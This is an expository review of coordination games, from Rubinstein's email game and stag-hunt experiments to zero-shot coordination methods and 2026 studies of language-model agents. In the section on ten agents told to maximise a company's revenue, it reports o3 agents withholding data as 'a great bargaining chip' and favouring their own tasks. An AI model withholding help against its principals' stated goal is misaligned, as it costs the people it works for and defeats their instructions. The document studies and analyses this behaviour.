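After ten confirmations, both players know that B would be best, both know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. The argument still implies that they choose A. If the kind of day were common knowledge, meaning that these levels never ended, both choosing B would be an equilibrium on rare days.

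Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that two people with ten confirmations would really play safe. But Morris (2000) showed in *Faulty Communication* that the result still holds with more realistic timing and extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, so it doesn't depend on an odd detail of the message system.

The problem disappears in *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”*, where a mediator informs both players instead of one player informing the other. With the payoffs above and a separate 1% risk of loss for each message, Ana can be 99% sure on receiving hers that Ben has received his. If Ben chooses B whenever he hears from the mediator, her expected payoff from B is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95, so both can safely choose it. They do much better than after ten confirmations, despite having far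 fewer levels of knowledge about each other. Coordination fails in Rubinstein's version because, when a player's last message gets no reply, it is always slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was.

### Obvious choices and people who seem alike

Players who can't communicate may still find an option that stands out. Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of such focal points in 1960, wrote that using them may depend "more on imagination than on logic". For example, two people who get the same prize if they name the same building can both name the most famous one in town.

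Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested how reliably prominent labels help players coordinate in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). When both players earned the same amount from either match, prominent labels produced frequent coordination. When one match paid one player very slightly more and the other match paid the other player slightly more, labels became much less effective and mismatches became common. Both players still had far more to gain from matching than from winning the small difference, but each now had to guess whether the other would follow the label, insist on the extra money or concede it. A tiny fall in preference similarity can therefore greatly reduce welfare.

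Seeming alike can make players more willing to try for the best outcome, even when their payoffs stay the same. In *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, Chierchia and Coricelli (2015) had 68 people choose between a safe sum, from $1 to $15, and an option that paid $15 only if their partner chose it too. Before each set of choices, participants saw whether their partner identified with the same three personality traits as they did. They took the risk more often with partners who seemed similar, but only when they liked the traits and saw them in themselves.

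Similarity had no detectable effect when participants liked the traits but didn't identify with them, though it should have helped if people simply wanted to be kind to similar partners. Chierchia and Coricelli conclude that similarity works partly by making the partner seem predictable. A second game supports this. Its risky option paid $15 only if the partner did *not* choose it, and participants chose it less often with similar partners, presumably because they expected those partners to choose it too.

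Believing that a partner was similar raised expected payoffs by about 50 cents in the stag hunt and 14 cents in the second game, calculated by pairing each person's choice with the distribution of other participants' choices. The experimenters invented the partners' trait ratings because too few participants actually agreed on the right words. The study therefore shows that people are more willing to rely on a partner they believe is similar, but it does not show that similar people coordinate better.

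On average, participants became indifferent between the two stag-hunt options when the safe sum was $9.98. Risk dominance favours the safe option for safe sums above $7.50. As in the first round of the minimum-effort game, people were more willing to rely on others than risk dominance implies.

### What brings groups back

Talking helps, especially when both players can do it. Devetag and Ortmann describe a stag hunt in which both players got 1,000 points for choosing the stag together, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter got 800 whatever the other player did. Players who changed partners from round to round usually failed to coordinate on the stag without communication. Many still failed when only one of them could send a message, but failure disappeared when both could. A hare hunter in this game gains nothing by misleading the other player, unlike in Aumann's version, so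 the experiment doesn't settle whether talk would work when players have a motive to lie.

Changes to the payoffs can also help. If an extra unit of effort cost 5 cents instead of 10, a player would need only a 25% chance that everyone else would match it. With fifteen others, each would have to be about 91% likely to match it, down from 95.5%. In the experiments Devetag and Ortmann review, lower effort costs and larger rewards at the best equilibrium led more groups to coordinate well. So did playing more rounds for smaller stakes, which makes it cheaper to try a higher effort and see who follows. That change didn't take groups all the way to the best outcome, however.

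Another remedy is to start with a small group. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber (2006) let pairs establish high effort and then added people slowly. Newcomers who had seen the group's record often kept effort high, so some large groups reached effort levels that groups starting at full size did not. The final group had the same payoffs either way, but its members had different evidence about each other.

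An auction produced the most striking recovery. The original experimenters had eighteen people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. Crawford reports that all eight groups reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups that had played without an auction settled on worse ones. The price rose to a level that players could earn back only at the best equilibrium, so anyone who paid it could infer that the other buyers also expected high effort. The buyers profited little, because the best equilibrium paid $1.30 and the next best $1.20, so a price that only the best could cover left each of them with at most 10 cents.

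A badly chosen incentive can leave players worse off even if it ends the coordination failure. Kets and colleagues analyse a subsidy for investing in a game where both players do best if both invest, but neither currently invests. A moderate subsidy may persuade only some players to invest, and they often do so alone. In the stag hunt, for example, a bonus of 1 for hunting the stag raises its payoff to 5 with a partner and 1 without. If each hunter now hunts the stag a quarter of the time, independently of the other, each expects 2.75, including the bonus, compared with 3 when both always hunted hares. Kets and colleagues prove that such a loss occurs when mismatches greatly reduce payoffs and the subsidy is not very high.

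Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, whereas Colin Camerer, to whom they were responding, had written in 2003 that it is common. The experimental results hardly conflict. Large groups repeatedly fail to coordinate well when effort is costly, members can't communicate and pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, and relaxing these conditions often helps. The disagreement is over which conditions are typical outside the laboratory, and experiments can't settle that because the experimenters choose the conditions. Most colleagues can talk to each other, which favours Devetag and Ortmann, but many projects can't finish until the slowest person does.

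### Caring more, or reasoning differently

Closer preferences would help the sixteen students, up to a point. If they pooled their earnings and split them equally, everyone would get the group's average, making this a common-payoff game. An extra unit of effort would then cost the student who makes it only a sixteenth of 10 cents, and would still bring her 20 cents if everyone else matched it. The chance of everyone else matching it that she needs to break even would fall from one half to 1/32. If the fifteen others choose independently, each has to be only about 79% likely to match her.

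That is a large improvement, but everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium, because a student who is sure that somebody else will choose 1 lowers the average by trying harder. Perfectly shared preferences make it easier to escape a bad equilibrium when players are unsure what the others will do, but they don't help when everyone confidently expects the worst outcome.

Complete devotion to others has the same limitation. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) study Berge equilibria in *Mutual support in games*. In a Berge equilibrium, each player gets the most the others could give them, given that player's own strategy. Players who care only about each other will look for outcomes of this kind. In Aumann's stag hunt, only the joint stag hunt qualifies, because when both hunt hare, each would get 8 instead of 7 if the other switched to stag. But in High-Low, both High-High and Low-Low qualify,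 since each player helps the other most by matching the other's choice.

Colman and colleagues regard team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different forms, as a complete solution to such games when players care about their joint payoff. A team reasoner starts by asking what is best for the group rather than predicting what the others will do, so she never considers Low-Low. In the minimum-effort game, she would choose 7.

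As in High-Low, her choice is best only if the others reason the same way, and here all fifteen must. If each is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all of them do is again 46%. Fewer than a third of Van Huyck's students in large groups opened with 7, which gives little reason for even that much confidence. Team reasoning explains very well why people choose High in High-Low, but in a large group that depends on its weakest member, a player who was unsure what the others would do is now unsure whether they all reason as she does.

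Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, propose a motive that doesn't require anyone else to share it. Their moralist asks, to some extent, "what if everyone did this?" A player with degree of morality κ, between 0 and 1, counts only her own material payoff but evaluates each strategy as if every other player would independently copy it with probability κ. An altruist also counts other players' payoffs, but takes their strategies as given.

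If Ben plays Low, a moralistic Ana gets 1 from Low and values High at 2κ, because she imagines that Ben would copy her with probability κ. When κ is above one half, she switches to High, so Low-Low is no longer an equilibrium, whereas it remains one under any amount of altruism.

Alger and Weibull study groups of any size that choose between a good norm and a bad one. Someone who follows the good norm gets *a* for each other person who follows it, and someone who follows the bad norm gets a smaller amount, *b*, for each other person who follows that one. They prove that the bad norm is an equilibrium at any degree of altruism, because someone who abandons it alone gets nothing and lowers everyone else's payoff by *b*. Among equally moral players, it stops being an equilibrium when their degree of morality, κ, exceeds *b*/*a*.

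A single moralist can leave everyone worse off, however. When *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and a group of five has one moralist, with κ above one half, there is an equilibrium in which she follows the good norm alone and gets 0, while the four selfish members follow the bad norm and get 3 each. If she had followed the bad norm too, all five would have got 4.

With more moralists, the same stubbornness can bring the whole population to the good norm. When the good norm is worth four times as much as the bad one, a selfish person switches once more than 20% of the others have. Someone with κ = 0.1 switches after about 14% have, and someone with κ slightly above 0.25 switches even if no one else has. If just over a fifth of a large population have κ slightly above 0.25, the rest eventually follow, even if all of them are selfish.

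The minimum-effort game requires a much higher κ. When everyone else is at 1, a moralist who considers choosing 7 gains only in the imagined case where all fifteen others copy her, which has probability κ¹⁵. She chooses 7 only if this probability exceeds one half, so κ has to be above about 0.955. In a pair, anything above 0.5 is enough.

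## Partners who must read a signal with no agreed meaning

In Cat and Dog, two players can reach the best outcome in two ways and nothing in the rules favours either, whereas every student in the minimum-effort game knew which choice would be best if everyone made it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced Cat and Dog to study AI agents that have to cooperate without having trained together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) had language models play it.

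Ana and Ben stand on opposite sides of a wall. Ana sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and makes one of four moves. She can turn on a light on Ben's side or leave it off, without losing points. She can remove the wall, which lets Ben see the pet but deducts 5 points. Or she can quit, which ends the game with 1 point. If she doesn't quit, Ben either guesses the pet or quits. A correct guess scores 10 points, a wrong guess scores −10, and quitting scores half a point. Both players receive the same total, so this is a common-payoff game.

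### Two perfect codes and a safe plan

If both players take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, Ben always guesses right and they earn 10. They also earn 10 if both use the opposite code. Each code is a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. But if Ana uses one code and Ben the other, he is wrong every time and they get −10.

Friends could settle on a code in advance, but strangers can't. If Ben reads the light correctly with probability *q* and always guesses, the expected reward from signalling is

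10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

If Ben reads the signal correctly half the time, the expected payoff from signalling is 0. Removing the wall loses 5 points but lets Ben earn 10, so it yields a certain 5 as long as he names the animal in front of him. Signalling beats that only if *q* is above 3/4, the same confidence a stag hunter needed when a hare was worth 3. Signalling isn't worthwhile with a cautious partner either. If Ben can't read the light, he should quit for half a point, and Ana would have done better to quit herself.

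Removing the wall is therefore the best plan for strangers, although it earns only half of what a shared code would. Team reasoning doesn't improve on it, because Ben can know that the pair wants one of the two codes and still not know what the light means.

### Self-play, cross-play and other-play

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of making agents that can cooperate at their first meeting with partners someone else built. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning method developers should all use if their agents will meet in games nobody can foresee and the developers can't agree on strategies beforehand.

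An agent's self-play score is what it earns when paired with itself, and its cross-play score is what it earns with an independently made partner. Self-play is also a common training method in which one learner controls all the players. In 2021, Hu and colleagues trained ten agents on Cat and Dog this way. The agents learned to signal, but about half of the pairings earned 10 and the rest −10.

In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. The levers have no labels, so two self-play agents that each settled on one of the nine will match one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. A better method would have to lead both players to the tenth lever, because its different reward makes it the only one they can both single out.

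Other-play changes self-play training so that agents make such choices. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. During training, each agent plays with a partner that follows the same strategy under a random relabelling. If *J*(π₁, π₂) is the expected reward when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. In Cat and Dog, one relabelling swaps "on" and "off". Any code then works half the time and earns 0 on average, while removing the wall earns 5 under every relabelling.

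Hu and colleagues tested other-play mainly on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. The best possible score is 25. Agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with independently trained partners. Other-play, which here shuffled the colours, raised the score with independently trained partners to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score. An extra training task, predicting which cards were safe to play or discard, raised the score with such partners to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

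Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. A high cross-play score with partners trained the same way is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

Other-play also leaves some arbitrary choices open. Suppose two players pull one of two identical levers twice, and each sees the other's first choice. If they match by luck, they can match again by both staying or by both switching. Neither rule depends on how the levers are labeled, so other-play rates them equally, and two separately trained agents may adopt different ones. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that such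 ties can make other-play suboptimal and that a shared tie-breaking rule fixes this. They didn't consider the problem solved, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without prior arrangements such as an agreed tie-break.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play to swaps that do more than relabel. Five Hanabi agents trained with eleven such swaps scored an average of 23.59 with partners that played the same strategy with the swaps applied. This is an easier test than playing with an independently trained partner.

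Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no list of symmetries. Each agent assumes that all past moves were random but that all future moves will be sensible. A light switched at random carries no information, so Ben ignores it. A removed wall still shows him the pet, and Ana can count on him to use what he sees. Agents trained this way removed the wall and earned 5 points both with themselves and with each other. An agent that expects its partner to keep acting at random quits for 1 point instead.

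In Hanabi, off-belief agents averaged 20.85 in cross-play without using any codes. Hu and colleagues then repeated the training three times, each time assuming that past moves came from the previous generation of agents instead of a random player. The final agents scored 23.76, compared with 21.77 for other-play agents in the same tests. With a bot that imitated human players, they scored 16.76 and the other-play agents scored 8.55.

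### What language models did with the light

Language models can play a game from a written description, without practice. They have also learned from much of the same text, so they might share conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games with two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules, its role and the history of play, and chooses each move. A code agent receives the rules and writes a program for both roles, which plays without further help from the model. The prompts explained cross-play and asked for strategies that would do well in it, so the agents had the same goal and knew that their partners would be strangers.

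GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the code agents' programs. The table averages the five models' scores. In "same model" cross-play, one model wrote each of the two programs independently.

| Game | What the players must do | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal the pet | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
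| Ad-hoc Conventions | Signal or reveal the right lever, for ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad-hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender doesn't know which signal each button shows | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a move, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
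| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a high payoff | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, numbered differently for each player | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, the programs earned nearly the maximum with themselves and slightly less than zero with other models' programs. Gemini's programs all used the same code, so they earned 10 with each other but −1.6 with the rest. Claude's programs averaged −7.5 even with each other. Each model's same-model figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three pairs of programs, but the gap between self-play and play with other models is large.

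Coordination failed in different ways in the other games. In Brittle Bridge, where a collapse carries a 1,000-point penalty, some programs written by Claude and DeepSeek brought the bridge down even when paired with copies of themselves, so mismatched conventions can't be the whole explanation. In Permuted Levers, scores were higher in cross-play than in self-play. If two identical programs both switch to the lever their partner has just pulled, they keep swapping levers and never pull the same one. A partner that follows a different rule can break the cycle.

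To save money, the researchers ran only two text agents on all nine games, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with itself. Both had high failure rates in seven of the nine. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and ended with zero or less in 9% of games, while Grok averaged −0.75 and ended with zero or less in 53%.

The models' written reasoning from one failed game shows how this happens. Gemini 3 Pro, in Ana's role, wrote that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, in Ben's role, treated the light as a warning and called "on" for dog the "natural convention". It guessed dog without considering quitting.

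Many code agents looked for a more objective rule and chose alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog. But some put "on" before "off", while others put "off" first because they treated off and on as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order also puts "off" first. An agent working from a German description would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

Labels sometimes help. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs earned about 9.5 because most matched move A with card 1 and move C with card 2, whereas a method that ignores labels would earn a safe 8. This matching resembles the focal points people use, and it fails when two options stand out for different reasons. In another game, the agents had to choose between the lever with the highest payoff and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six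 runs.

The same kind of mistake happened in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable card, but the hint also touched a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never hint at a useless card, so it played the useless card and lost the game with a score of 0. People who play Hanabi often follow that convention, so GPT-5.2's reading was sensible, but Gemini hadn't followed it.

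### More reasoning, newer models and identical partners

Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best plan for strangers. In Ana's role they removed the wall, and in Ben's role they quit when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is far larger than Qwen3-14B, turned on the light no matter which pet it saw, so its signal carried no information.

More reasoning had mixed effects. In Cat and Dog, pairs of GPT-5 mini text agents averaged 3.2 at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention and expect their partner to follow it. They report the same decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores at low, medium and high effort (1.2, −0.75 and 0.4) differ too little, given the margins of error, to show a trend.

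Reasoning helped three newer models in Ana's role. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0% of trials at low effort and 74% at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 6% to 11%. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials, so the newer GPT model was much worse at this. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a code, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 in every game it played in Ana's role.

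Hayler and colleagues also told some models that their partner was an identical copy. If a model has a consistent idea of the natural code, it can safely use that code with a copy and earn 10. But GPT-5.2 cut its rate of removing the wall from about 75% to 5% and turned the light on for both pets. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, they removed the wall in only about half of trials, down from over 95%. In Ben's role, these models guessed more often instead of quitting. A copy has the same preferences and way of reasoning, but it can read the light only if the light depends on the pet, and these models didn't ensure that it did.

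### A shared text of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that independent developers would all give to their agents. The developers would have to agree on the text but not on a strategy for any particular game.

In the researchers' own version, an agent checks whether a plan uses a signalling code that another equivalent code could replace, or assigns roles that two symmetric players could swap. If either is true, the agent should avoid the plan. This is close to a verbal statement of other-play, and it rules out both codes in Cat and Dog.

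With this text in the prompt, pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast earned 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. So did all sixteen pairings of four models, including the two newer ones, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the text, those pairings averaged 3.3. When the models were shown examples of good coordination from other games, they averaged 4.3, but each pairing played only five games, so that gain could be chance. The text lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five.

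Players who avoid every arbitrary code can lose many points in a longer game. In Ad-hoc Conventions, the players have ten rounds, and revealing the right lever each time earns 50. They could instead use the first round to establish a code. Ana sends an arbitrary signal. Instead of guessing its meaning, Ben quits for half a point and then learns which lever was right. He now knows what the signal means, so they can earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Without the text, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, but both earned 50 with it.

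In Brittle Bridge, the text led paired Grok players to wait for each other to go first. Their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, but their average score improved from −150 to −16 because waiting lowers the score far less than a collapse does.

The text helped code agents less. In cross-play between different models, it raised their Cat and Dog score from −0.5 to 4.5, but it lowered their Tiny Hanabi Fixed score from 9.5 to 7.1, which is below the safe plan's score of 8. Some programs must have kept the alphabetical code while their partners abandoned it or changed how they read it. So a principle can spoil a convention that agents already share if only some of them apply it.

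Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such texts automatically, keeping those that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning text tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable "under several plausible partner interpretations". It is about a third as long as the handwritten text and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent. It also modestly improved cross-play between different models. Neither text improved the text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi.

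### Programs that models test and revise

The code agents in these experiments wrote their programs in one go. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write a program, run it against itself and revise it. The models had to submit the version they thought would do best with an outside partner, but they couldn't test it with one.

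Programs written by AI models nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in several hard games. In a version of Yokai, a cooperative memory game, agents trained by a standard self-play method scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 and 7.3. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention as they play, agents trained by self-play fell from 194 in self-play to −30 in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs fell only from 231 to 218.

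The models' goal mattered as well as their ability. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. Partners in these games can watch each other and adapt, so the results don't settle what the newest models would do with a single unexplained light.

In full Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.5 in cross-play, well below the 23.8 of off-belief learning. But with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, Fable's programs scored 14.9 and off-belief learning scored 5.2. After Chirra and colleagues gave the model a written description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. Such a description specifies what particular hints mean, which a coordination-friendly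 definition does not, so partners can use signals instead of avoiding them.

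## Language models that share a goal and still fail each other

The rules of Cat and Dog give both players the same score, but developers who put several AI agents to work on one project can usually only tell each agent what to aim for and hope that it does. If the group then does badly, the agents may not have the goal they were given (a failure of preference), they may expect the wrong things of each other (a failure of belief), or they may be unable to carry out a plan they would all accept (a failure of skill). A bonus for helping might fix a failure of preference but do nothing for a failure of skill. Experiments from 2026 partly distinguish these three failures.

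### Familiar games told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. The models being tested read each scenario separately from each side and recommended an action for that side. The pair of recommendations counted as a success if it gave the two parties the highest possible total payoff.

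The fifteen models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, and two models each from the Llama and Qwen3 families. On average they reached the best total in 61% of scenarios.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
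| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Coordination, with two equally good matches | 180 | 80% | 92% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3 30B) |
| Coordination, with each side favouring a different match | 141 | 47% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 23% (GPT-5 Nano) |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% (most models) | 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B) |

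In the stag-hunt scenarios, both parties like joint cooperation best, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it only 31% of the time, partly because both answers have to be right. A model that recommended the risky option three times out of four, independently on each side, would score 56%. The safe equilibrium is often the risk-dominant one, and a party who doubts the other should choose it, so playing safe doesn't show that a model has a different goal. The problem seems to be what each side believes about the other. That doubt is self-fulfilling, because the other party was the same model reading the other half of the story. When Cobben and colleagues combined answers from different models, the average over all games fell by 6 points.

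In the simple coordination game, the parties only have to make the same choice, and choosing at random would succeed half the time. With the payoffs written into the story, the models matched in 85% of scenarios, but shuffling the order of the options lowered this by 10.5 points. Many models had been choosing whichever option came first, which works only if both parties see the options in the same order. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they presumably relied more on what the options meant.

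The stories made a large difference in games where interests conflict. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the success rate by 10.6 points, averaged over 14 models. When the models saw the prisoner's dilemma payoffs without a story, they ended in mutual defection about 91% of the time. One explanation is that the stories mention patients, voters and possible war victims, who have no payoffs in the table. If a model gives weight to their welfare, it is playing a different game from the one in the table, because the story has changed its preferences over the options rather than its beliefs or skill.

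The prisoner's dilemma results are also hard to call failures because the models were acting as advisers. Whatever the rival state does, the minister in the story does better by accelerating. Claude Opus 4.5 usually recommended the choice that was best for the two parties together, and Grok 4.1 Fast the one that was best for its client. The stag hunt and the simple coordination game don't have this ambiguity, since the worse outcome is bad for both clients.

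Cobben and colleagues added institutions to the stories for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the success rate by 31 points. Messages and contracts helped less on average, and in Chicken they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26% and 38%, respectively. Models often went straight once they read that the other side would swerve.

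### Ten copies told to help each other

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment that requires almost no strategy. Ten copies of one model work for twenty rounds in an imaginary company. The researchers divide 100 pieces of information among them, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. Completing one earns the agent $10,000 and brings it a new task. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like without penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. In the prompt, the researchers tell each agent that "your goal is maximizing the system's overall revenue" and ask it to cooperate.

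The best plan is for each agent to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A simple program following this plan averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, software sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer them, so a willing group should do well. In the other, software truthfully answered every request the agents made, so a poor result points to a lack of skill. They also tested two remedies in the original set-up: spelling out the best plan in three short steps, and paying the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. The table gives the tasks completed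 as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Original | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
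| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so it was willing to help but poor at asking. OpenAI's o3 did the opposite, and its written reasoning suggests that it deliberately withheld information. One o3 agent described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip", and about 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

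Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but this is less convincing. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, but a group that was only unwilling to share would not have reached 50%. Only 0.1% of its notes contained language suggesting withholding. With requests automated, o3-mini also submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%. Withholding can't explain why an agent fails to submit a finished task. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it. The same may be partly true of o3, which submitted 43% of its finished tasks when requests were automated and all of them when answers were automated. The test therefore measures skill well, but its measure of willingness also partly reflects skill.

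### What the instruction establishes

Telling a model to maximise the group's revenue doesn't guarantee that it prefers outcomes with more revenue. An agent's choices are the evidence for its preferences. Answering a request costs nothing and helps the group, so an agent that understood the task and cared only about the group's revenue would answer every one, but the o3 agents often left requests unanswered.

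Yadav and colleagues stress that withholding data earned these agents nothing. That is true of any single transfer, but the game lasts twenty rounds. An agent that wants revenue for itself and expects others to trade rather than give has a reason to keep its data to trade later. The prompt may encourage this, because it includes a board showing how much each agent has earned. When the researchers hid the board, public notices and the agents' earlier notes, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini. It fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, although that estimate is imprecise.

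The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. If o3 had been reliably pursuing the group's revenue, it would already have been answering requests, and the bonus would have changed little. But the explicit steps, which didn't change the payoffs, also raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Instructions alone should not have so large an effect on a model with a settled preference for withholding. More plausibly, GPT-5-mini hadn't worked out what the general goal required of it, or it gives more weight to specific instructions than to general ones. A group can therefore fail to act on a shared goal even when none of its members prefers a different one.

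General capability hardly predicted output across the eight models (the correlation was 0.16), but the sample is small and all the models date from 2025. In program-writing experiments by Chirra and colleagues, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, weaker models scored lower both with themselves and with outside partners. Those games reward only a joint score, so players have no individual earnings to protect, and the games test skill and belief more than willingness to cooperate.

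### Partners who reason alike

Models can also cooperate more while their preferences stay the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The prompt described the other agent's decision-making as some percentage "similar to yours", and explained that this meant how alike the two reason when they face the same problem. It added that both were independently maximising their own points and that the other agent saw the same information. The prompt therefore signalled similar reasoning but left the players' preferences in conflict.

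When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it did, six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when similarity was 80%, but it went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Each of these rates comes from only ten answers.

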